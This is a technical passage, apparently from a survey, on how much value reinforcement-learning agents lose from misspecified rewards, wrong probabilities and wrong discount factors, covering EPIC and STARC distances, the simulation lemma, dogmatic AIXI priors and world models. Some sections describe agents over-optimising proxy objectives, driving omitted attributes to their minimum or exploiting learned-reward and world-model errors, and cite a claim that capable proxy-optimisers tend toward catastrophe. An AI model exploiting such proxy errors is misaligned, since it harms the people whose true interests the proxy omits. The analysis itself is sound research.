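Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between reward functions, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), that ignores shaping and rescaling. EPIC first converts each function to a standard form shared by all its shaped variants, then calculates the correlation *r* between the two forms over a chosen distribution of transitions between states. The distance is √((1−r)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect anticorrelation.

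They also proved a regret bound, regret being the value that the agent loses by optimising the wrong function. It is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D/(1−γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the correct rewards, and K reflects how well the chosen distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. The bound goes to zero with D, even in environments that nobody has tested, but the constants are large. With 10 states, 2 actions and a uniform distribution, K can be as high as 200. If ‖R‖ is 1 and γ is 0.99, the distance has to be below about 0.0003 before the bound drops below 100.

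Skalse and colleagues object that this bound measures regret against the wrong yardstick. ‖R‖ can be huge even if the best and worst policies have almost the same value, and then the bound permits the agent to lose everything that was at stake. Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also ignores a further harmless change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's average. They proved that for any STARC distance *d*, the regret is at most

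U × d × (value of the best policy − value of the worst)

for some constant U. They also proved a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, on the worst regret that can result from preferring one policy to another by the wrong function. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

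*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version in which 0 means that two functions rank policies in the same order, 0.5 means that the rankings are unrelated, and 1 means that they are opposite. This scale puts the examples above in almost the reverse of their order under Definition 4.

| Agent's utility function | Largest error per step | STARC distance | Value loss |
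|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the key, by shaping | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both actions rated 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | up to 2 |
| Worse action rated 0.0001 higher | 0.01 | 1 | 1.99 |

STARC distances also track regret better in practice. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same norms. For a simulated robot arm, however, they had to estimate distances from samples, and the estimates were inaccurate. The estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance between the function and its exact negative was only 1.7.

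Definition 4 is still useful alongside these distances. The STARC theorem proves that the constant U exists but doesn't give its value, which depends on the environment, whereas Theorem 9 gives a number. The STARC proofs also assume finitely many states, while the model of Everitt and colleagues has infinitely many histories. The proof that STARC limits regret and the proof of Theorem 9 both bound the error in any policy's value, then double that bound.

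### Features left out

A more serious objection is that utility functions are seldom wrong by a small amount everywhere. Designers forget some things and leave out others because they are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

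Their example is a system that recommends content. Four attributes matter: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0. True utility is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, true utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the system's own objective is only 10 at this point, so it keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at 0. True utility is then 14.1, which is less than at the start.

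Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is typical. If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. True utility then ends up below any given level if that minimum is low enough and if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute are roughly enough to meet the second condition.

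Definition 4 is of little use here because the resulting bound, though correct, is too loose to be reassuring. Dividing all utilities by 20 to fit the range from 0 to 1 gives an error of up to 0.71, the most the omitted attributes can contribute. Adding the most favourable constant to the system's objective halves the error to 0.35, and with γ = 0.99 Theorem 9 then allows a loss of 71. The system actually loses about 29 if it goes straight to its preferred state and stays there.

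As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider stopping the robot from changing any attribute that its objective omits. Any gain in its objective is then also a gain in true utility, but in the example this would achieve nothing, because diversity and well-being already take up nearly all the resources. Their best result combines this restriction with regular updates to the objective. The person first asks the robot to trade off two attributes, the one that would benefit most from extra resources and the one that would suffer least from losing them. These could be revenue and diversity, and the trade brings both to 5. The person then asks the robot to do the same with engagement and well-being, and true utility reaches 20. This requires the robot to leave alone things that nobody has told it about, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult.

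### Large errors in rare situations

A utility function can also cover everything that matters and still assign badly wrong values to a few outcomes. This is a particular worry when a system learns its reward function from data, because training typically reduces the average error over the data rather than the largest error anywhere.

Imagine 1,000 possible actions, of which 999 are worth 0.9 and one is worth 0. The learned function values the 999 correctly but assigns the bad action a value of 1. Its average error is 0.001 if the data cover all actions equally. A perfect optimiser takes the bad action at every step and loses 90 out of 100, while an agent that picked actions at random would lose only 0.09. The optimiser does worse because it always finds the action with the highest learned utility, which here is the only action the function gets wrong.

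Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed average error, some data distributions allow high regret. The main cause is distributional shift: the optimised policy visits situations that were rare in the data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that if the average squared error is ε, then for any learning method there is some true reward function for which the regret is of the order of √(Cε), plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. C reflects how much more often the chosen policy may visit a situation than it appears in the data. In the example with 1,000 actions, C is 1,000 and ε is 0.001, so √(Cε) is 1, close to the actual loss of 0.9 per step.

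Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true objective a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to optimise it safely. Their lower bound is the product of a factor that grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer and 1/*p*, where *p* is the highest probability with which a well-informed agent could bring about any particular outcome. The proxy has to identify many acceptable outcomes because most will turn out to be out of reach. They conclude that the amount of information required is prohibitive, and that a capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind will tend to cause a catastrophe.

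Whether this bound is prohibitive depends heavily on the inputs. If safe performance means an average utility of 0.5, optimising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and *p* is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues have much harder cases in mind, such as an agent that maintains a company's software, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the utility of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the requirement would still be enormous. This is the weakest step in their argument, since people convey a good deal about what they want with a few examples.

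They also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent optimises it only weakly. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing only that much improves on an uninformed policy if the agent stays close enough to that policy and some uninformed policies are better than others.

### When the error really is small everywhere

Definition 4 rules out all these failures by assumption, since it limits the error wherever optimisation takes the agent, including places that no data cover. This is a best case, but theorists still rely on it because it makes a guarantee possible without knowing anything about the environment. For instance, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) assumes that at least one of the reward functions available to the learner is within a fixed distance of the true one in every situation.

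The assumption is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that utility is a weighted sum of known features, each between 0 and 1, and that only the weights are uncertain. If the errors in the weights add up to at most 0.01, the utility function is off by at most 0.01 at every history, and the agent loses at most 2.

The same reasoning applies if the agent's utility function leaves out a feature with weight *w*. Adding the constant w/2 to the function brings the error down to w/2 without changing any choice, so the loss is at most w/(1−γ). Leaving out a feature with a weight of 0.01 reduces total utility by at most 1 out of 100, even if the agent drives that feature to its minimum and keeps it there. The recommendation system did so badly because the two attributes missing from its objective could account for most of the total utility. To use Theorem 9, a designer needs an upper limit on how much the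 omitted features could matter, but doesn't need to know what they are.

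## Planning with slightly wrong probabilities

An ε-ignorant agent optimises perfectly, but its probabilities for the next percept are slightly wrong. In the machine example, the agent lost 0.4 because a single prediction was off by 0.01. An agent that plans further ahead relies on a chain of predictions, and if each is off by 0.01, it can lose nearly everything.

### Measuring an error in probabilities

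The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event, where an event can be a single percept or a set of percepts. Suppose there are four percepts, each with a correct probability of 0.25, and the agent assigns 0.255 to each of the first two and 0.245 to each of the last two. Each percept's probability is off by only 0.005, but the agent's probability for the event "one of the first two" is 0.51 instead of 0.50, so the distance is 0.01. The distance always equals half the sum of the absolute differences for the individual percepts.

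In Definition 5 of Tětek and colleagues, a belief has absolute error ε if this distance is at most ε after every history and action. Their Definition 6 limits the ratio of the probabilities instead. A belief has relative error ε if, for every percept *e*,

1/(1+ε) ≤ ρ(e | ha) / ρ*(e | ha) ≤ 1 + ε

The two definitions treat rare percepts very differently. If an accident has a probability of 0.0001, an absolute error of 0.01 allows the agent to estimate it at 0.0101, which is about a hundred times too high. A relative error of 0.01 keeps the estimate between 0.000099 and 0.000101. Bounding the relative error is stricter, since a relative error of ε implies an absolute error below ε/2.

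Everitt and colleagues use "ignorant" differently. Their ignorant agent may assign perfect probabilities to percepts, but it predicts the future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions, even after it has replaced that policy. The ε-ignorant agent foresees the effects of modifying itself but is slightly wrong about the environment.

### How errors compound

The proof of the loss bound uses coupling, which runs two random processes side by side on the same random draws. For the new machine, both processes use one number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The machine works in the real world if the number is below 0.60, and in the world the agent imagines if it is below 0.59. The two worlds therefore disagree only when the number falls between 0.59 and 0.60, which happens 1% of the time. Any two distributions at distance ε can be coupled in this way so that their outcomes disagree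 with probability ε.

Now run a fixed policy in both worlds. While the percepts agree, the histories are identical, so the policy takes the same action in both and the next percepts agree with probability at least 1−ε. After *t* steps, the two worlds therefore still agree with probability at least

(1−ε)ᵗ

With ε = 0.01, this is 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and 1% after 459.

Once the worlds have split, the proof assumes the worst, that every later step is worth 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The expected utility of a step then differs between the worlds by at most the probability that they have split by that time. If the first utility comes before the first percept, adding up the discounted differences gives

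(1 + γ + γ² + …) − (1 + γ(1−ε) + γ²(1−ε)² + …) = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

This is the most by which the agent can misjudge the value of any policy. With the running numbers, it is 100 − 50.25 = 49.75. (The second term is what a perfect score would be worth with a discount factor of γ(1−ε), so the error works rather like extra discounting.) By Lemma 8, the loss is at most twice the misjudgement, which gives Theorem 11 of Tětek and colleagues: an ε-ignorant agent loses at most

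2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε))

or 99.5 out of 100.

### The simulation lemma

The standard result on planning with an inaccurate model is older. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, presented algorithms that explore an unknown environment and achieve a near-optimal return in polynomial time. To analyse them, they needed to know how far errors in the agent's model could distort its estimates of value. In its modern form, and with correct utilities, their simulation lemma limits the misjudgement to

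γε/(1−γ)²

Many papers have an extra 2 in the denominator because they measure the error by the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance.

The usual proof uses a one-step lookahead. Let M be the agent's largest misjudgement of value at any history. The agent assigns at most ε of the probability to the wrong percepts, and since values run from 0 to 1/(1−γ), this changes its estimate by at most γε/(1−γ). It also misjudges the value of the next history by up to M, which discounting reduces to γM. So M ≤ γε/(1−γ) + γM, which rearranges to the lemma. With the running numbers, the lemma bounds the misjudgement by 99 and the loss by 198, though no agent can lose more than 100.

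Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, identified why the one-step argument gives a loose bound. It adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, so with ε = 0.01 the total reaches 1 after 100 steps and then keeps growing, although no more probability can be misplaced. They instead tracked the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, and showed that each step preserves at least a fraction 1−ε of it. This is the coupling argument in another form. When the rewards are correct, their bound on the misjudgement is the same formula that Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak had derived four years earlier.

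They also proved that the bound can't be improved. In their example, an agent is in a state that pays 1 at every step and lasts forever, but its model gives a probability ε of slipping into a worthless state at each step. The state is worth 100, but its value under the model is 50.25, a difference of exactly 49.75. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from what a model is trained to do well, because the analysis of the gap can't be tightened.

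For small errors, the old lemma is nearly as good, and Lobel and Parr showed that it is the best linear approximation to their bound. The table gives the resulting limits on the loss when γ = 0.99.

| Absolute error ε | Simulation lemma, doubled | Theorem 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 198 | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

An agent with a horizon of 100 steps therefore needs probabilities accurate to about 0.0001 before either bound guarantees a loss below 2.

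### How much an agent can really lose

Doubling a tight bound on the misjudgement does not always give a tight bound on the loss. To test whether their bound on the loss is tight, Tětek and colleagues constructed an environment in which each step is worth 1 until the first bad percept and 0 afterwards. Action 1 never brings a bad percept, and action 0 brings one with probability 0.02. The agent believes that the probability is 0.01 for both actions, each an error of 0.01. It is therefore indifferent and may always take action 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or 33.6, while always taking action 1 is worth 100, so the agent loses 66.4.

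The printed proof contains two slips here. It gives the value of the best policy as 2/(1−γ), which should be 1/(1−γ). It also states that the agent's loss is at most the misjudgement of a single policy, but the argument requires the loss to be at least that large, which holds because the loss is 66.4 and the misjudgement is 49.75. With the inequality reversed, the proof shows that the bound is less than twice what some agent loses, as the theorem states.

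A different example gets much closer. The agent makes an irrevocable choice between two options at the first step. The first option pays 1 at every step, but the agent believes that each step carries a 0.01 chance of a breakdown that would permanently end the payments. The second option never pays, but the agent believes that each step carries a 0.01 chance of a breakthrough, after which every step would be worth 1. The agent values the first option at 49.75 and the second at 50.25, so it chooses the second and loses 100, and no tie is needed. (Strictly, the correct probability of either event must be positive, but it can be arbitrarily small.)

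This is more than the 99.5 that Theorem 11 allows, because of a difference in timing. The printed formula is right if the first utility comes before the first percept, as in the definition of value that Tětek and colleagues give. In the equation for Q used throughout, the percept comes first. The two worlds then have one more chance to split before each utility, and the misjudgement becomes

1/(1−γ) − (1−ε)/(1−γ(1−ε))

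The bound on the loss rises from 99.5 to 100.5, and the loss in the two-action environment rises from 66.4 to 67.1. If utility comes first, the loss from the irrevocable choice is 99 instead of 100. Under either convention, an error of one divided by the horizon leaves no useful guarantee.

### Relative errors

Theorem 11 also includes the incorrect claim that the bound is tight up to a factor of 4 for relative errors. The supporting example adjusts the probability of the good percept by a factor of 1.01, as Definition 6 permits. But after action 0, the correct probability of the bad percept is 0.0197, and the agent assigns it about half that, 0.0099. Definition 6 applies to every percept, so the agent doesn't satisfy it.

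Errors compound much more slowly when they are small relative to the correct probabilities. If every probability is within 1% of the correct one, a single step provides almost no evidence about which set of probabilities is right, and telling them apart takes thousands of steps. By Pinsker's inequality, a relative error of ε gives a total variation distance of at most about ε√t/2 between the distributions over *t*-step histories. After 100 steps that is 0.05, compared with 0.63 for an absolute error of the same size. Adding up the discounted differences and doubling gives a maximum loss of about 9. If the bound of 99.5 were tight up to a factor of 4, some agent would lose at least 25.

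A designer should therefore much prefer a small relative error to a small absolute one. A small relative error is also much harder to obtain, because a percept with a probability of 0.0001 occurs only about once in 10,000 observations, so estimating its probability to within 1% takes a great many observations.

### Random errors

In Theorem 12, Tětek and colleagues suppose that each probability is either ε too high or ε too low, at random (and cut off at 0 and 1). They put the expected loss at

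1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/8))

which is 11.0 with the running numbers. The environment resembles the earlier one, except that action 0 now brings a bad percept with probability 0.01. Half the time the agent believes that action 0 is perfectly safe, and the proof argues that it takes this action at least one time in eight.

As with random errors in utility, the proof gives a minimum loss for only this one environment. As worded, it also draws the errors for different percepts independently, so the probabilities would usually not add up to 1. The example still works if one draws the error for the good percept and gives the bad percept the remaining probability. The version for relative errors has the same fault as before, because an agent that thinks action 0 is perfectly safe gives the bad percept zero probability.

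The loss is substantial because the agent has a new choice at every step and tends to choose actions whose safety it overrates. When the agent has no choices to make, random errors mostly cancel. For example, suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step and has a true probability of 0.99 of surviving each step. If the agent overrates every survival probability by 0.01, it thinks the machine will last forever and overvalues it by about 50. If each estimate is instead independently 0.01 too high or too low, the standard deviation of the agent's error in the machine's value is only about 2.5.

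### Learners and the definition

Definition 5 sets the same limit on the error at every step. The agent with the irrevocable choice could go 500 steps without a breakthrough, which it had considered less than 1% likely, and still assign a probability of 0.01 to one at the next step. An agent that learnt from experience would have come to doubt that estimate.

A learner cannot in general be treated as an agent with a small ε that becomes smaller, because the definition covers every history, including those in which the data are misleading. Suppose an agent estimates the bias of a fair coin by adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the tosses it has seen. After 50 heads in a row, it gives another head a probability of 51/52, or about 0.98. That history has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion, but because of it the agent's absolute error is at least 0.48, and Theorem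 11 rules out nothing when the error is that large.

The coupling argument is more flexible than the definition because it allows the limit on the error to change from step to step. If the limit at step *i* is εᵢ, the two worlds agree after *t* steps with probability at least (1−ε₁)(1−ε₂)…(1−εₜ). If the limit starts at 0.01 and falls in proportion to 1/√i, a typical rate for estimates that improve with data, this probability is at least 83% after 100 steps, compared with 37% for a constant limit of 0.01. The limit on the loss, measured from the first step, falls to about 30. This still assumes that the agent's errors shrink for every action, but the agent gets data only about the actions it takes.

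### Beliefs that experience never corrects

AIXI is a theoretical agent that starts with a prior over all computable environments, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted reward. Its prior gives every computable environment some weight, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a poor choice of weights can still make AIXI act very badly, and that further evidence may not correct this.

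"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic" prior for any computable policy π. Most of its weight goes to a hypothesis that matches an ordinary AIXI prior as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. The rest goes to the ordinary prior itself. If the threshold for π's expected value is set at 1% of the maximum, the first hypothesis has a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99%. Deviating from π is then worth at most about 0.99% of the maximum, so the agent follows π whenever it expects more than 1% from following it.

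While the agent follows π, it never gets evidence against the threat, because both hypotheses predict the same percepts and Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. Only deviating from π could distinguish them, and the agent considers that far too dangerous to try. If the reward is 1 for every correctly predicted bit, the agent could keep following a policy that predicts only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than random guessing. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture, by adding for each environment a copy that includes the threat and has much more weight.

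Such an agent can predict everything it observes very well. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy, but it can still be wrong about actions it never takes. If an untried action would in fact have high value, the agent's absolute error for that action is about 0.99, so it isn't ε-ignorant for any small ε, and more experience on its present path won't change that. This is the clearest case in which an agent's accuracy on the data it has seen doesn't show how much value it is losing.

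Leike and Hutter note that a very short horizon removes the problem in the bit-prediction task, because an agent that cares only about the current step ignores later punishment. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, if their horizon grows without limit. An agent with a fixed γ doesn't meet that condition.

The more general remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. Under the dogmatic prior above, the agent would ignore the threat after about one draw in a hundred. But the threat might be real. Leike and Hutter point out that another exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

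Ordinary businesses face a milder version of this choice. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a retailer that sets each shop's orders using a simulator fitted to past sales. When a shop sells out, the retailer can't tell whether a larger order would have sold too. If demand drifts in a way that affects only orders the retailer never places, refitting the simulator to new sales doesn't reveal the drift, and the total loss grows with the square of the time the system runs. Detecting the drift requires trying other orders, which lose money if demand hasn't changed and they are worse than the usual ones. In a simulated fleet of vending machines, no strategy improved on the original policy by more than a few per cent when stocking mistakes were cheap. When mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many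 machines, running randomised experiments on some of them usually did best.

### Learned world models

AI systems increasingly plan with world models, which are learned simulators that predict what will follow from an action. The system feeds each prediction back in to obtain the next one, so errors accumulate. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that a planner may exploit these errors by assigning high value to plans that would never succeed in reality. The imaginary breakthrough is an extreme example. Luo and colleagues explain that some systems look fewer than about 10 steps ahead in a learned model because the error grows with the square of the horizon. With an error of 0.01 per step, the real and predicted worlds still agree 90% of the time after 10 steps.

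Total variation distance is a poor measure for some of these models. If a robot's next position is certain and the model predicts it one millimetre off, the two distributions have no overlap, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) therefore measures how far apart the predicted and actual states are, and assumes that similar states lead to similar states and rewards. Its bound on the misjudgement is proportional to

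1/((1−γ)(1−γL))

where L limits how much a gap between two states can grow in one step under the agent's policy. If gaps halve at every step, old errors fade and the bound grows only in proportion to the horizon. If gaps persist at the same size, L is 1 and the squared horizon returns.

Even a suitable distance doesn't show whether an error matters for a particular decision. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the predicted transitions can reverse the ranking of two actions. It also proves that a model can be at a total variation distance of 1 from the truth and still value every policy correctly, for example if it is wrong only about the colour of a light that affects nothing. Definition 5 therefore has the same weakness as the definition of misalignment, because it measures the size of an error but not its consequences.

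Their bound for a given policy multiplies the distance at each step by the gap between the best and worst values that the model assigns to what could come next, so an error matters little where the likely outcomes are about equally good. They propose that an agent should depart from its default behaviour only if the advantage predicted by its model exceeds the possible error in the comparison. In the machine example, the ignorant agent thinks that keeping the old machine is better by 0.59. But the new machine is worth either 0 or 100 from the next step on, so an error of 0.01 in its chance of working could shift the comparison by 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99. If replacement were the default, an agent following the rule would replace the old machine and avoid the loss of 0.4.

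Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on three benchmarks in which a language model has to call software tools correctly. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 63% of tasks on average without a world model and on 51% when it always followed one. With the rule, it succeeded on 92%.

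## Discounting the future too heavily

The last of the four deviations is impatience, which means using a discount factor γ below the correct one, γ*. The size of the error is the gap between γ and γ*. Tětek and colleagues call these agents "ε-impatient" in their summary, although the definition contains no ε. In the machine example, an agent with γ = 0.98 kept the old machine and lost 0.4. In the worst case, an agent with the same discount factor loses about a hundred times as much.

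### Two purposes of discounting

Whether 0.98 is a mistake depends on what the discount factor represents. It may represent how much somebody values later rewards, or a real risk that those rewards will never arrive. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking down permanently after every step, 0.98 is the correct factor, and using it does not make the agent impatient.

A discount factor may also simply make planning easier. Covering 99% of the total weight takes only 44 steps with γ = 0.9, compared with 459 for γ = 0.99. If there are two actions and no uncertainty, comparing every plan of that length means comparing 2⁴⁴ of them, about 18 trillion, instead of 2⁴⁵⁹, a number with 139 digits. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, list the discount factor among the design choices in reinforcement learning. They observe that people who work with simulated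 environments tend to use the large factors familiar from Atari games, while real-world applications with little data often ignore everything beyond the immediate reward. (A short horizon can also help when the agent's model is too poor to plan far ahead with.)

An agent that discounts for convenience must be judged by a separate standard, because an impatient agent that optimises perfectly for its own γ loses nothing by that measure. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) compares this to a child who eats candy before bed. The child does what is best for γ = 0, and the parent who objects is using a higher discount factor. All losses below are calculated using γ*.

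### The worst pair of futures

For the other two kinds of bounded knowledge, Tětek and colleagues put an upper limit on how far the agent could misjudge a policy, then doubled that limit. For impatience, they looked for the worst case directly.

Take the policy that is best by γ* and the policy that the impatient agent follows. Let Δₜ be the expected utility of the first at step *t* minus that of the second. Each Δₜ is between −1 and 1. The agent prefers its own policy, or is indifferent, so by its own discount factor the better policy has no advantage:

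Δ₁ + γΔ₂ + γ²Δ₃ + … ≤ 0

The agent's loss is the same sum with the correct discount factor:

Δ₁ + γ*Δ₂ + γ*²Δ₃ + …

The problem is to make the second sum as large as possible without making the first one positive.

Suppose γ = 0.98 and two steps are ten apart. Raising the later Δ by 0.1 and lowering the earlier one by 0.1 × 0.98¹⁰, or 0.082, leaves the agent's sum unchanged. But discounted at γ* = 0.99, the later increase is worth 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.090, at the time of the earlier step, so the loss grows. The same trade works for any two steps, because γ* discounts any delay less than γ does. One can repeat it until the early differences are all −1 and the later ones are all 1. For the loss to be largest, the agent's sum must also be exactly zero, since otherwise one could increase the loss by raising some Δ a little.

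In the worst case, then, the impatient agent gets everything now and nothing later, and it could have had nothing now and everything later. If the switch comes after *k* steps, the agent values the first future at (1−γᵏ)/(1−γ) and the second at γᵏ/(1−γ). These are equal when

γᵏ = ½, or k = −1/log₂ γ

which is the point that splits the agent's total weight in half. Calculating the same two values with γ* and subtracting gives the loss:

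(2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1−γ*)

Since *k* is rarely a whole number, this is an approximation. Theorem 13 of Tětek and colleagues rounds *k* up to a whole number K and gives step K an intermediate difference, so that the agent is exactly indifferent. The exact bound is

(γ*ᴷ + γ*ᴷ⁻¹ − 1)/(1−γ*) − γ*ᴷ⁻¹(γᴷ + γᴷ⁻¹ − 1)/(γᴷ⁻¹(1−γ))

For γ = 0.98 and γ* = 0.99, both formulas give 41.67. The bound holds at every history because the agent faces the same kind of problem each time it re-evaluates its future.

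The approximation has a misprint in the paper. Both in the summary of results and after Theorem 13, the exponent of γ* appears as 1/log₂ γ, without the minus sign. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the printed formula would give a loss of 182 out of a possible 100. The definition of *k* in the paper does have the minus sign. (The appendix also introduces the proof as one about an agent whose discount factor is too large, although the theorem assumes that it is too small.)

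### How much impatience can cost

For γ = 0.98, *k* is 34.3. Suppose the agent must choose irrevocably between two futures. The first gives a utility of 1 at each of the first 35 steps and 0 afterwards, and the second gives 0 for the first 35 steps and 1 at each step afterwards. The agent values them at 25.3 and 24.7, so it chooses the first. Their values under γ* are 29.7 and 70.3, so this choice loses 40.7. Adjusting the utilities at the 35th step until the agent is almost indifferent raises the loss to 41.7.

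For γ = 0.9, *k* is only 6.6, so this agent would rather have seven perfect steps followed by nothing forever than wait seven steps for a perfect score at every later step. By the correct standard, the first future is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

| γ | Horizon in steps | k | Largest loss (γ* = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.989 | 91 | 62.7 | 6.5 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 34.3 | 41.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 74.6 |
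| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 87.2 |

When both discount factors are close to 1, the largest possible loss is roughly a fraction 2^(1−r) − 1 of the ceiling, where *r* is the agent's horizon divided by the correct horizon. An agent with half the correct horizon can therefore lose about 41% of the ceiling, whether the correct horizon is 100 steps or 10,000.

There is a quicker way to get a slightly weaker bound. For any fixed policy, as *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) states in a lemma, changing the discount factor from γ* to γ changes the value by at most

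(γ*−γ)/((1−γ*)(1−γ))

This is the difference between the two ceilings, 100 − 50 = 50 for γ = 0.98. Lemma 8's doubling, which would give 100 and rule out nothing, is unnecessary here because utility is never negative. A lower discount factor can then only reduce a policy's value, so the agent may underrate the better policy but cannot overrate its own. The loss is therefore at most 50, and Theorem 13 improves this to 41.7. For γ = 0.9, the two bounds are 90 and 87.2.

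Most environments offer a less stark choice. In an example from Denis, an agent can stay where it is for a small reward at every step, or walk for H steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Staying is better if the small reward exceeds γ^H. With a small reward of 0.2 and a walk of 100 steps, the two options are equal when γ is about 0.984. Under γ*, staying is worth 20 and walking is worth 36.6. An agent with γ = 0.98 therefore stays and loses 16.6, while an agent with γ = 0.985 walks and loses nothing.

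In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a threshold of this kind always exists, and raising γ above it no longer improves the policy. But the threshold can be very close to 1. If the walk took 1,000 steps, the threshold would be about 0.998, and an agent with γ = 0.99 would also stay put.

Lefebvre and Durand use this threshold as the correct discount factor and tighten an earlier bound that takes the environment into account. If the threshold is 0.99 and γ is 0.98, the bound is 50 in the worst case, the same as the difference between the ceilings. It falls to 1 if the values the agent assigns to states using γ differ by at most 1. It falls to zero if actions don't affect the next state, because the agent then has no reason to give up reward now for reward later. This supports the common practice of ignoring the future in recommender systems, provided that today's recommendations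 don't affect the results of tomorrow's.

### An agent that is too patient

Tětek and colleagues set aside the agent with γ above γ*, but they note that the same method covers it. The profitable trade now runs in the opposite direction, so in the worst case the agent chooses everything later when it should have chosen everything now. The switch still comes where γᵏ = ½, and the loss is

(1 − 2γ*ᵏ)/(1−γ*)

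An agent with γ = 0.995 has twice the correct horizon. It will accept nothing for about 138 steps if every later step is perfect, and it can lose 50.2. With γ = 0.999, ten times the correct horizon, it will give up the first 693 steps and can lose 99.8. Agents whose horizons are too short by the same factors can lose 41.7 and 87.2, so in the worst case an agent loses more by being too patient than by being too impatient. A discount factor very close to 1 is therefore not a safe default for a designer who believes γ* is correct, though it makes more sense for one who would rather not discount at all.

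### Why an impatient agent keeps to its plans

An agent that discounts exponentially carries out its plans, however little it cares about the future. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that no other form of discounting guarantees this if the weight of a future date depends only on how far away it is.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, proved a more general result for agents that act in discrete steps and whose weights may also change with age. Such an agent is consistent in every environment only if the relative weight of any two dates never changes as it ages. Their proof uses a choice between two dated rewards. Suppose that at step 1 the agent gives step 11 a weight of 0.9 relative to step 10, but at step 10 the relative weight is only 0.5. The agent can have either 0.7 at step 10 or 1 at step 11. At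 step 1, it plans to wait, because 0.9 is more than 0.7. At step 10, it takes the 0.7, because that is more than 0.5. Whenever the relative weight of two dates changes, the agent will change its mind in this way if the earlier reward is between the old and new ratios and the later reward is 1.

Strotz's result follows if weights depend only on delay. Seen from step 1, the weight of step 11 relative to step 10 is the effect of the tenth step of delay. Seen from step 10, it is the effect of the first. For this relative weight to stay the same over time, for these and all other dates, each extra step of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, γ.

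Discounting can be consistent without being exponential if the weights depend on the date instead of the delay. An agent that weights every step up to step 1,000 equally and ignores later steps never reverses its plans as time passes. An agent that gives step *t* the weight 1/t² is also consistent, and it becomes more far-sighted as it gets older. At step 100, about half of its remaining weight lies in the next 100 steps, while at step 1,000 about half lies in the next 1,000.

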